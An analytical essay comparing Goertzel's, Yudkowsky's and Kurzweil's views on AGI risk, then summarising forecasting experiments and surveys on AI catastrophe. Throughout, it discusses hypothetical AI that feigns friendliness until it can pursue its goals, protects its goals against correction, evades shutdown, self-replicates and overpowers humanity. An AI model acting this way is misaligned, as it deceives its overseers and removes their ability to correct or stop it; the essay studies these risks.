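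Goertzel thinks human values are fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will keep changing along with technology. But no society has ever lost anything as basic as Yudkowsky's examples, such as the capacity for boredom, which people share even when they disagree about religion or politics. Yudkowsky also says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, so the variety of human cultures is little evidence against him.

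His examples have a different weakness. In each, a single mind controls the whole future and pursues its values as far as it can. A missing value would do much less harm if several systems shared power, or if people could still correct the AI. So how much fragility matters depends on whether there is a hard takeoff.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agree that human values are too complicated to write down as a short list of rules. Goertzel calls them fuzzy and always shifting, and says people grasp them mainly through experience and empathy, so he concludes that an AGI should learn them by living among people. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, an idea he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Goertzel considers this proposal good science fiction but not feasible.

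### Takeoff and proof

Goertzel considers a hard takeoff possible but can't estimate its probability. He thinks it is very unlikely until some AGI has obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expects progress to that point to be fairly gradual, which would leave time for experiments. He would build artificial toddlers, scientists' assistants and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. People would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

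In a conversation about SIAI (GiveWell 2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, similarly predicted that teams of people and computers would surpass human ability in any given field before computers did so alone. He included the study of intelligence, so such teams might develop tools that made SIAI's work obsolete before anyone had an AGI.

Yudkowsky's k model gives Goertzel little reason to change his mind, since it doesn't include a probability of a sudden takeoff. A more serious problem for Goertzel is that his experiments' results may not hold for a much smarter system. The Arbital article discusses an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Such an AI could work out that pretending to be nice for now would get it more paperclips later. An artificial toddler would be too simple to think of this, so its good behavior would be weak evidence about a system that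 could. Goertzel would need a way to tell real goodwill from pretense before a takeoff began.

Goertzel says he has no strong sense of the odds that a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would end well. He also doubts that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine would assume that current physics is right, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a mathematical goal. He suspects that any mind able to run on realistic hardware will be partly unpredictable. He has sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

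Yudkowsky's reason for wanting the goals right beforehand is that an AI would protect them. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it, because he doesn't want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. In the same way, an AI that wanted paperclips would refuse to become kind, since it would then make fewer paperclips. Any mistake still in its goals at takeoff would therefore be permanent. (The same reasoning suggests that good goals would last too.)

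If Goertzel is right that proof is impossible, it doesn't follow that building AGI is safe. Someone who accepted the other premises could conclude instead that nobody should build it, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares now recommend.

### What the premises imply together

Goertzel did not assign probabilities to the premises, but hypothetical ones show how much small doubts matter. If each premise has a probability of 0.9, given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66%. At 0.7 each, it is 24%, and at 0.5 it is 6%. Two people can therefore both think each premise is more likely than not and still disagree about whether disaster is more likely than not.

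But multiplying all four together probably understates the case for the Scary Idea. The claims about random minds and fragile values are mainly reasons to expect a takeoff to end badly, not separate conditions for disaster. If disaster needs only a hard takeoff and a bad ending, giving each a 90% probability makes disaster 81% likely, and giving each 50% makes it 25% likely.

A defender of the Scary Idea can also reply that disaster could happen in several ways. Designers might choose the wrong goal, training might instill a different goal from the one they chose, or a good goal might change as the AI rewrote itself. If each of these had an independent 30% chance of causing disaster, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That is about the same as the chance that four independent premises, each 90% likely, are all true. Muehlhauser used similar reasoning about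 the intelligence explosion, rather than disaster, when he called it "a convergent outcome of many paths".

This reply is weaker if the routes share an assumption. All three routes would be fatal only if the AI could overpower humanity. If the chance of that is 50%, adding more routes that depend on it can't raise the total chance of disaster above 50%.

Goertzel wanted SIAI to drop the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to the last of these. He said the idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He planned to try to formalize it and write up whatever survived. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel made a similar admission. "In my case just like yours," he wrote, "reason is far weaker than intuition." He had a strong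 intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would be benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that both were plausible.

Goertzel also appealed to other people's opinions in 2010, naming Hanson, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as knowledgeable people who had encountered SIAI's arguments and did not accept the Scary Idea. By 2025 he was calling Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* an influential work against AGI and saying that Yudkowsky had already expressed every idea in it. Either Bostrom had changed his mind or Goertzel had misread him, and in both cases the 2010 list of dissenters is weaker evidence than it seemed.

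### Optimizers and self-organizing minds

Much of the 2012 debate was about whether an AGI would be an optimizer, a system that chooses whatever actions best achieve its goals. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to get what you want in many fields. He relied on Bostrom's argument that many intelligent systems will try to stay in existence, gain resources and keep their goals intact, because doing so usually helps achieve a wide range of final goals (things wanted for their own sake). This is why Yudkowsky's side expects an AI to be dangerous even if its final goal has nothing to do with people.

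Goertzel answered that a subgoal can be useful without an AGI being likely to adopt it. He thought the argument assumed that AIs would compete and evolve by something like natural selection, whereas engineers might design them carefully, or the AIs might form a network of partly merged minds. He also doubted that "optimizing" describes a superintelligence well. He compared that description to a dog thinking of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but misses most of what people do. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so he expected real minds to run largely on other processes.

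Muehlhauser's argument about planning is stronger than Goertzel's. A system that plans can work out that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off, even if it didn't evolve. Goertzel may be right that an AGI would do many things besides planning, but people will want AGIs that plan well, because much of their usefulness would come from planning. Even occasional planning could produce the subgoals that worry Yudkowsky.

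Goertzel is trying to put his view into practice with Hyperon, which his teams at SingularityNET and TrueAGI are building. In his 2025 essay he describes AGIs as open-ended, self-organizing systems that seek to survive and to outgrow themselves, and that develop together with their surroundings. He wants Hyperon to understand itself, reflect deeply and act as a moral agent. He says that designing it this way doesn't guarantee safety, but makes a good outcome more likely than designing a system to pursue only a narrow reward, such as predicting the next word.

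Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by making that kind of prediction. Goertzel says that scaling them up will not produce AGI, because they lack the necessary cognitive architecture. Much of his optimism depends on this. If a company did reach AGI with a language model, his hopes for Hyperon's architecture would not apply to it, and by his own reasoning it would be the riskier kind. A commenter on the essay pointed out that, contrary to Goertzel's claim, Yudkowsky and Soares do not call beneficial AGI impossible, since their warning is about superintelligence built with methods like today's. That narrows the gap between Goertzel and Yudkowsky only slightly. Yudkowsky was already arguing that values are fragile in 2009, long before large language models existed, and he would want to know how Hyperon's designers could be sure of its goals.

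Goertzel's other safeguard is decentralization. He thinks an AGI would be less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people helped to build and govern it, much as open-source software is often safer than closed software. Decentralization could stop a single company or government from imposing its own goals, but it would not help if nobody knew how to give an AGI the goals people had agreed on. It also conflicts with Goertzel's own view in 2010, when he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff. Open release would make it easier for such people to get those systems.

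### Are intelligence and values independent?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The Arbital article distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a superintelligence that wants only paperclips is possible. In the strong form, such an agent would also need no special complication or defect. If someone paid you enough for each paperclip, you could work out how to make a great many, and an AI could use the same reasoning simply because it wanted paperclips. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

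Goertzel told Muehlhauser that this might be true but that nobody should care what is possible "in principle". He instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that different levels of intelligence tend to go with different goals in the actual world. He could not believe that a superintelligence would devote itself to reshaping every molecule in the universe into Mickey Mouse, which he called a stupid goal. He doubted Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi for the same reason. A reader replied that people already spend their lives happily studying pi without having a built-in goal to do so.

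Muehlhauser said the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel then said, more precisely, that an AGI that could interact freely with the world and revise its highest goals as it learned would be very unlikely to arrive at that goal. The Gandhi argument implies that an AGI that already had the goal would refuse to change it. Goertzel answered that real minds aren't driven purely by explicit goals, so their goals drift.

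Goal drift alone doesn't help Goertzel's case, because an AGI that could drift away from a goal about Mickey Mouse could also drift away from kindness. He needs a reason to expect goals to drift toward something good, and in 2012 he had only the intuition that stupid goals are out of harmony with the cosmos. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later LessWrong essay, also argues that goals change in a definite direction as minds improve, but toward drives such as self-preservation. So a person can reject the claim that intelligence and values are independent without being optimistic about AGI.

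In 2025 Goertzel accepted that someone could in theory give a very intelligent mind very stupid values, but argued that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and people extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do. He said LLMs already show this connection to a limited extent, because training can meaningfully influence how they behave.

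MIRI accepts in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, another page on the book's website, that some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but it treats this as a fact about humans and not a law that applies to all minds. An AI whose only goal was to make tiny titanium cubes would get better at making cubes as it got smarter. Goertzel's animal examples are also less independent than they look. Mammals nurse their young, and many live in groups, so natural selection may have favored care and intelligence together, a history that an AI would not share.

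Goertzel's evidence from LLMs fits better with his conclusion that people can teach values to an AI than with his claim that intelligence itself brings good values. If training can change a model's behavior, then its values depend on how people train it, which is what you would expect if intelligence and values were independent. To show that intelligence brings good values, he would need evidence that models become kinder as they become more capable, without anyone training them to. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could understand morality well enough to ace an ethics exam without caring about it or acting on its answers. Good behavior in present models is some evidence for Goertzel, but weaker evidence about systems that no longer depend on people.

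Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagree less about orthogonality than they appear to. MIRI says that the thesis is about what is possible, and implies nothing about how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. Goertzel accepts the possibility, but has long complained that people defend it and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint. MIRI's page avoids this mistake by basing the likelihood on a separate claim about gradient descent. A reader of the Muehlhauser and Goertzel debate suggested that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that we can infer something about an AI's goals from its intelligence. That seems right, but Yudkowsky must still show that disaster is probable.

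### The cost of delay

Goertzel's opponents also have to account for the people who would die while AGI is delayed. He thinks advanced AGI would cure diseases and greatly extend life, so he answered the Holocaust comparison by saying that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns is "killing my grandma". Muehlhauser agreed that involuntary death is bad and that technology could prevent it. But Yudkowsky thinks a badly made AI would destroy everything of value in the future, which he considers a much larger loss than the deaths of everyone now alive.

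Two people can therefore agree on the risk and still choose differently. Suppose both think that building AGI now has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that waiting 20 years would reduce it to 5%. Suppose also that a good AGI would prevent all deaths, and that 60 million people a year die without it, or 1.2 billion over the 20 years. One of them counts only these deaths, while the other also counts 100 billion future people who would never live if humanity died out.

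| | Build now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without future people | 0.8 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Expected loss with future people | 10.8 billion | 6.6 billion |

With these numbers, the person who leaves out future people would build now and the one who counts them would wait if waiting lowers the risk by between about 1 and 15 percentage points. If it lowers the risk by more than 15 points, both should wait. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so if waiting made it reasonably safe, he could recommend waiting even if he ignored future generations.

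Goertzel also doubts that waiting would make people safer. He thinks humanity may be unable to manage its other technologies without AGI's help. In 2010 he left open the option of pausing after the early experiments, but by 2025 he thought halting AGI was nearly impossible. He feared that attempts to stop it would drive the work underground or hand control to a small elite. He also worried that between early AGI and superintelligence, mass unemployment in countries that couldn't afford a basic income might lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns.

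Goertzel told Muehlhauser that society asks for much less evidence from people who want to try something than from people who want to stop them. Most technologies do develop this way, but it is a poor rule for an experiment that could kill people who never agreed to take part.

### Where the three stand

Goertzel expects AGI around 2029, as Kurzweil does, or possibly a little sooner, although he told Muehlhauser that Kurzweil's extrapolations were more precise than the evidence justified. The description of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says only that companies have a good chance of building superintelligence within "years or decades". Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says the book treats losing control of superintelligence as the default outcome. MIRI has published a draft treaty alongside the book.

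| | Yudkowsky | Goertzel | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Superintelligence in years or decades, with no date | AGI around 2029, possibly sooner | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity by 2045 |
| Speed of takeoff | Possibly days, possibly years | Fairly gradual up to human level, with a hard takeoff possible after that | Gradual, over about sixteen years |
| Route to AGI | Better software, perhaps by scaling up present methods | New architectures such as Hyperon, not scaled-up language models | Cheaper computing and principles learned from the brain |
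| Default outcome | People lose control and everyone dies | Uncertain, but probably good if people raise AGI well | People merge with machines and become far more intelligent |
| Recommended action | Stop the work by international treaty | Build AGI openly, under decentralized control, and learn from experiments | Continue, and build defenses against particular dangers |

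## Experiments in which people who disagree about AI risk tried to persuade each other

Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil have argued in essays, interviews and occasional exchanges, but nobody recorded how sure each of them was before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has recorded this for other people in two experiments. Participants on opposite sides gave probabilities, spent weeks considering each other's arguments, and then gave probabilities again.

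### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-term events, and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's summary of its forecasts and reasons. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

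AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median expert saw a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put these at 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

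Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers also asked participants to predict what the others would say. People who did this well gave lower risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may be because people who understand the other side worry less. It may also be because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which leads those with unusual estimates to predict the group badly. An expert who put the risk at 32% could score poorly for that reason alone, whether or not the estimate was right.

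The blogger Scott Alexander explained the lack of convergence more simply: he thought many participants had never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organizers said their experts included well-published AI researchers. Another participant said that discussion within the teams had tailed off.

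### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute designed its second experiment partly to answer these critics. The experiment ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 people. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their views well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

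The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They wrote to each other on a forum and met on video calls every two weeks in pairs, one from each side. Each had to summarize the other's view, and then the pair looked for cruxes. The organizers also gave the skeptics essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most skeptics attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

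The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
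| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Each group's median forecast moved towards the other's by about a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. The change in the skeptics' median overstates how far they moved towards the concerned group, because five of them raised their forecasts but four lowered theirs, and their mean fell.

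Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, another now gave more weight to the possibility that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. There was no similar group that followed the news but skipped the discussions, so nobody can tell how much the discussions contributed.

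People who do research with their opponents on subjects other than AI risk don't often switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had done research jointly with people they disagreed with. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, though many came away with a more precise idea of when each theory held.

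### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things later in the century and beyond, or disagreed about something more fundamental than AI.

To check understanding, the organizers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave the same arguments for the skeptics' side as the skeptics did: that many things would have to go wrong quickly, that killing every human is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The skeptics could also explain the concerned participants' arguments that progress had been faster than predicted, that nobody knew how to give an AI the right goals, and that companies had reasons to be careless.

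A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned side's arguments left out the first point on the concerned side's own list, that survival would also require many things to go right. This matters because if disaster requires every one of several doubtful steps, as in Goertzel's version of the Scary Idea, each doubt makes disaster less likely, but if survival requires them all, each doubt makes disaster more likely. The skeptics apparently understood the separate arguments for concern without seeing the problem as the concerned side did.

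Still, ignorance of the arguments can't explain most of such a wide gap. The participants had spent weeks on the question, and most on each side said they were satisfied with the other group, although three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation, but say that deeper understanding might take longer to reach.

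### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed about AI in 2100 only because they expected different things by 2030, they should have agreed once they imagined the same events. The organizers and participants therefore collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The organizers used these estimates to calculate the risk if the answer was no.

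Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by its value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer. An answer that would change someone's estimate dramatically adds little to the score if it is very unlikely. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, because if she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

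What Alice can expect to gain is certainty. In Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, the formula for a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is 0 for someone who is sure and 1 for someone at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is now 0.722. It would rise to 0.855 after a yes and fall to 0.627 after a no, for a weighted average of 0.707. Learning the answer to the crux would therefore reduce her uncertainty by 0.015 on average, about 2% of the reduction she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. That was typical of the better questions for the concerned group.

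A question can also have no value to a forecaster, because either answer would leave their estimate of the risk unchanged. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code for the project, a skeptic called Eve (all the participants' names are aliases) gives a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

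Six of the questions were worthless in this way to the median member of each group. They included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release, and whether AI would divide the political parties. Bad wording may have made some of the other questions less useful. One depended on four published examples of AI models pursuing subgoals such as gaining resources, and a concerned participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce to mean much.

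### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The crux that scored highest was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, were the pair with the median score on this question.

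| Estimated risk | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. With that figure, a plain weighted average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On their logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which they convert to about 1.2 points.

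Blake's view hardly changes whatever METR finds. If METR finds the abilities, Yael becomes more worried and the two end up further apart. They expect to converge only because METR is more likely not to find them, which would reassure Yael. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance, so this possibility added little to the expected convergence.

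Arithmetic also limits how much any question is likely to move a skeptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to evidence that would raise it to 1%, since a higher chance would mean that the present estimate is too low. People who disagree widely can still have a good crux. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests otherwise, on the grounds that people who had one would already disagree less. But in an example from the full study, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, and both think that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that transformation will happen, so they will almost agree by 2030, when they can see whether it has.

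The participants still disagreed after supposing the same events, so they were not in that position. If METR did find the abilities, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 25% and the median skeptic at 1%. If AI were creating and deploying new AI software by itself by 2030, the figures would be 30% and 0.21%. A skeptic could therefore watch the beginning of something like Yudkowsky's feedback loop and remain a skeptic. This is strong evidence against the idea that short-term expectations explain most of the gap. But nobody asked how people would react to several surprises together, which might change their estimates much more than one would.

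Better questions may also exist. Dai, Piao and colleagues asked eight language models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on events, and measured how far the market's odds moved when each crux was settled. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments. Good cruxes seem hard for machines to find, even when the main question will soon have an answer. One advantage over the 2023 experiment is that Dai and colleagues observed how beliefs changed, while Blake and Yael could only guess how theirs would.

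### What the groups expected after 2030

The third explanation had more support. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider range of outcomes over the next thousand years. They defined severe harm as AI causing extinction, halving the human population, or bringing people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
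| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

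"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI. So the groups agreed that such machines would very probably exist by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, as Yudkowsky and Kurzweil do. The concerned group expected the machines to displace people within a generation, but the median skeptic thought this would take until 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics thought it would probably never happen.

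In their written reasons and in three follow-up interviews, skeptics explained how machines could outdo people at nearly all mental work for centuries without taking charge. They said that the last few percent of tasks might include the important ones, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some skeptics, like Kurzweil, thought that people and AI might gradually merge.

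The two figures for the whole thousand years, 30% and 40%, are the study's best evidence of common ground, and several skeptics said that even a 1% risk was far too high. But the figures are close partly because the question covers so many outcomes over such a long period. A skeptic who expects misuse of AI to make life miserable in 2300 and a researcher who expects extinction in 2050 can both say 40%. They would want different precautions, and the skeptic might see no hurry. The gap between the groups also isn't explained by disagreement over whether a few people would survive. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

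Participants disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply about the danger. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the skeptics gave it 2%. But when they imagined that this had happened, ten of the 22 participants raised their estimate of the risk, eight lowered it and four left it unchanged. Some took such growth as a sign that people had powerful machines under control, and others as a sign that the machines had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

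### Whom and what each side trusts

The fourth explanation is that the groups differed in how they think about the future in general. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived on their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted demonstrations.

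This fits the way they answered, but it is harder to test than the other explanations. Nobody checked whether the same people also trust long arguments on other subjects. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested they may not, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason people have to make them, and that an argument that doesn't persuade good forecasters probably isn't strong enough. The forecasters' doubts would be stronger evidence if they had earned their records on similar questions, but in one large competition that tested superforecasters, the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

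The cruxes contain more direct evidence about trust. For each group, the most valuable question to be answered by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned participants' question was whether three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the goals its makers intend, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. One of the five was Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author.

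Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that second question said it would make no difference to them if the researchers changed their minds. One of them, Gus, said the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them later. This made it the worst of the short-term questions for bringing the groups together. Riley, who was concerned, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and to about 34% if they didn't, while Claire would stay at 0.0000001%. Since both expected the researchers not to change their minds, they expected to disagree about 10% more by 2030.

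Deferring to your own side is reasonable if you picked that side for its good judgment. Superforecasters earned their title with successful predictions, and the alignment researchers have studied the problem longest. But if you trust people partly because they already agree with you, their agreement is only weak evidence that you are right. Yudkowsky had the same problem when he used many-worlds to judge his critics.

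### How far the results apply

With 11 people on each side, one or two different recruits could have changed a median noticeably, and few of the cruxes had rankings clearly distinguishable from chance. The concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Its staff and others in the effective altruism movement recommended people who could explain the case for concern, which is a good way to find capable advocates but not typical researchers. Because the organizers picked both groups for their opinions, the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how divided the field is.

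The organizers also chose people who were good at collaborating and paid them for their time, so the conditions for persuasion were better than in most public arguments. This makes it more striking that their views moved so little. But the wording of the cruxes may have hidden some agreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary on LessWrong, a reader complained that several questions had unclear criteria. The reader said one criterion was much harder to meet than the others listed with it, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers if the model ran only on specialized hardware.

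None of the participants held Yudkowsky's view. The highest forecast in the concerned group was 65% at the start and 55% at the end, well short of his near-certainty about superintelligence built with present methods. The skeptics were not much like Goertzel or Kurzweil, who both expect AGI by about 2029. The study is better evidence of how hard it is to resolve such differences by argument than of which of the three is right.

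### A joint statement by opponents

Two camps with more public positions tried a different method in 2025. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its effects will spread over decades. In July, members of both camps met at a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

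Nicholas Carlini, another computer scientist, then drafted a statement of their shared views. Asterisk's blog published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, spreading gradually while people move to the tasks it can't do. They defined strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. All of them thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

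They also thought that AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Part of this agreement is weak, because saying that something is possible, or wouldn't be very surprising, doesn't commit anyone to much. They were more definite about policy. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that current AIs should not control critical systems, and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits. They wanted governments to build their own expertise and to watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up their AI research.

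Their remaining dispute is close to the argument over Yudkowsky's k model. *AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion once AI can do all AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and experience to hold it back, and doubt that anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory at all. In the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side also rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment.

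But Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if companies did build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal and their framework would have failed. The skeptics of 2023 made no comparable concession about any event before 2030. Strong AGI is therefore a much better crux for these two camps than METR's tests were for Blake and Yael. Its drawback is that, if *AI 2027* is right, an intelligence explosion could follow soon after the question is settled, leaving little time to act on the answer. Kapoor and colleagues say they are working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures earlier.

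## Surveys: how far AI researchers disagree, and about what

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment can't show whether AI researchers in general are as divided as Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil, but surveys are a better guide. They show wide disagreement about both when human-level AI will arrive and its dangers, though the answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

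### When machines will outdo people

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

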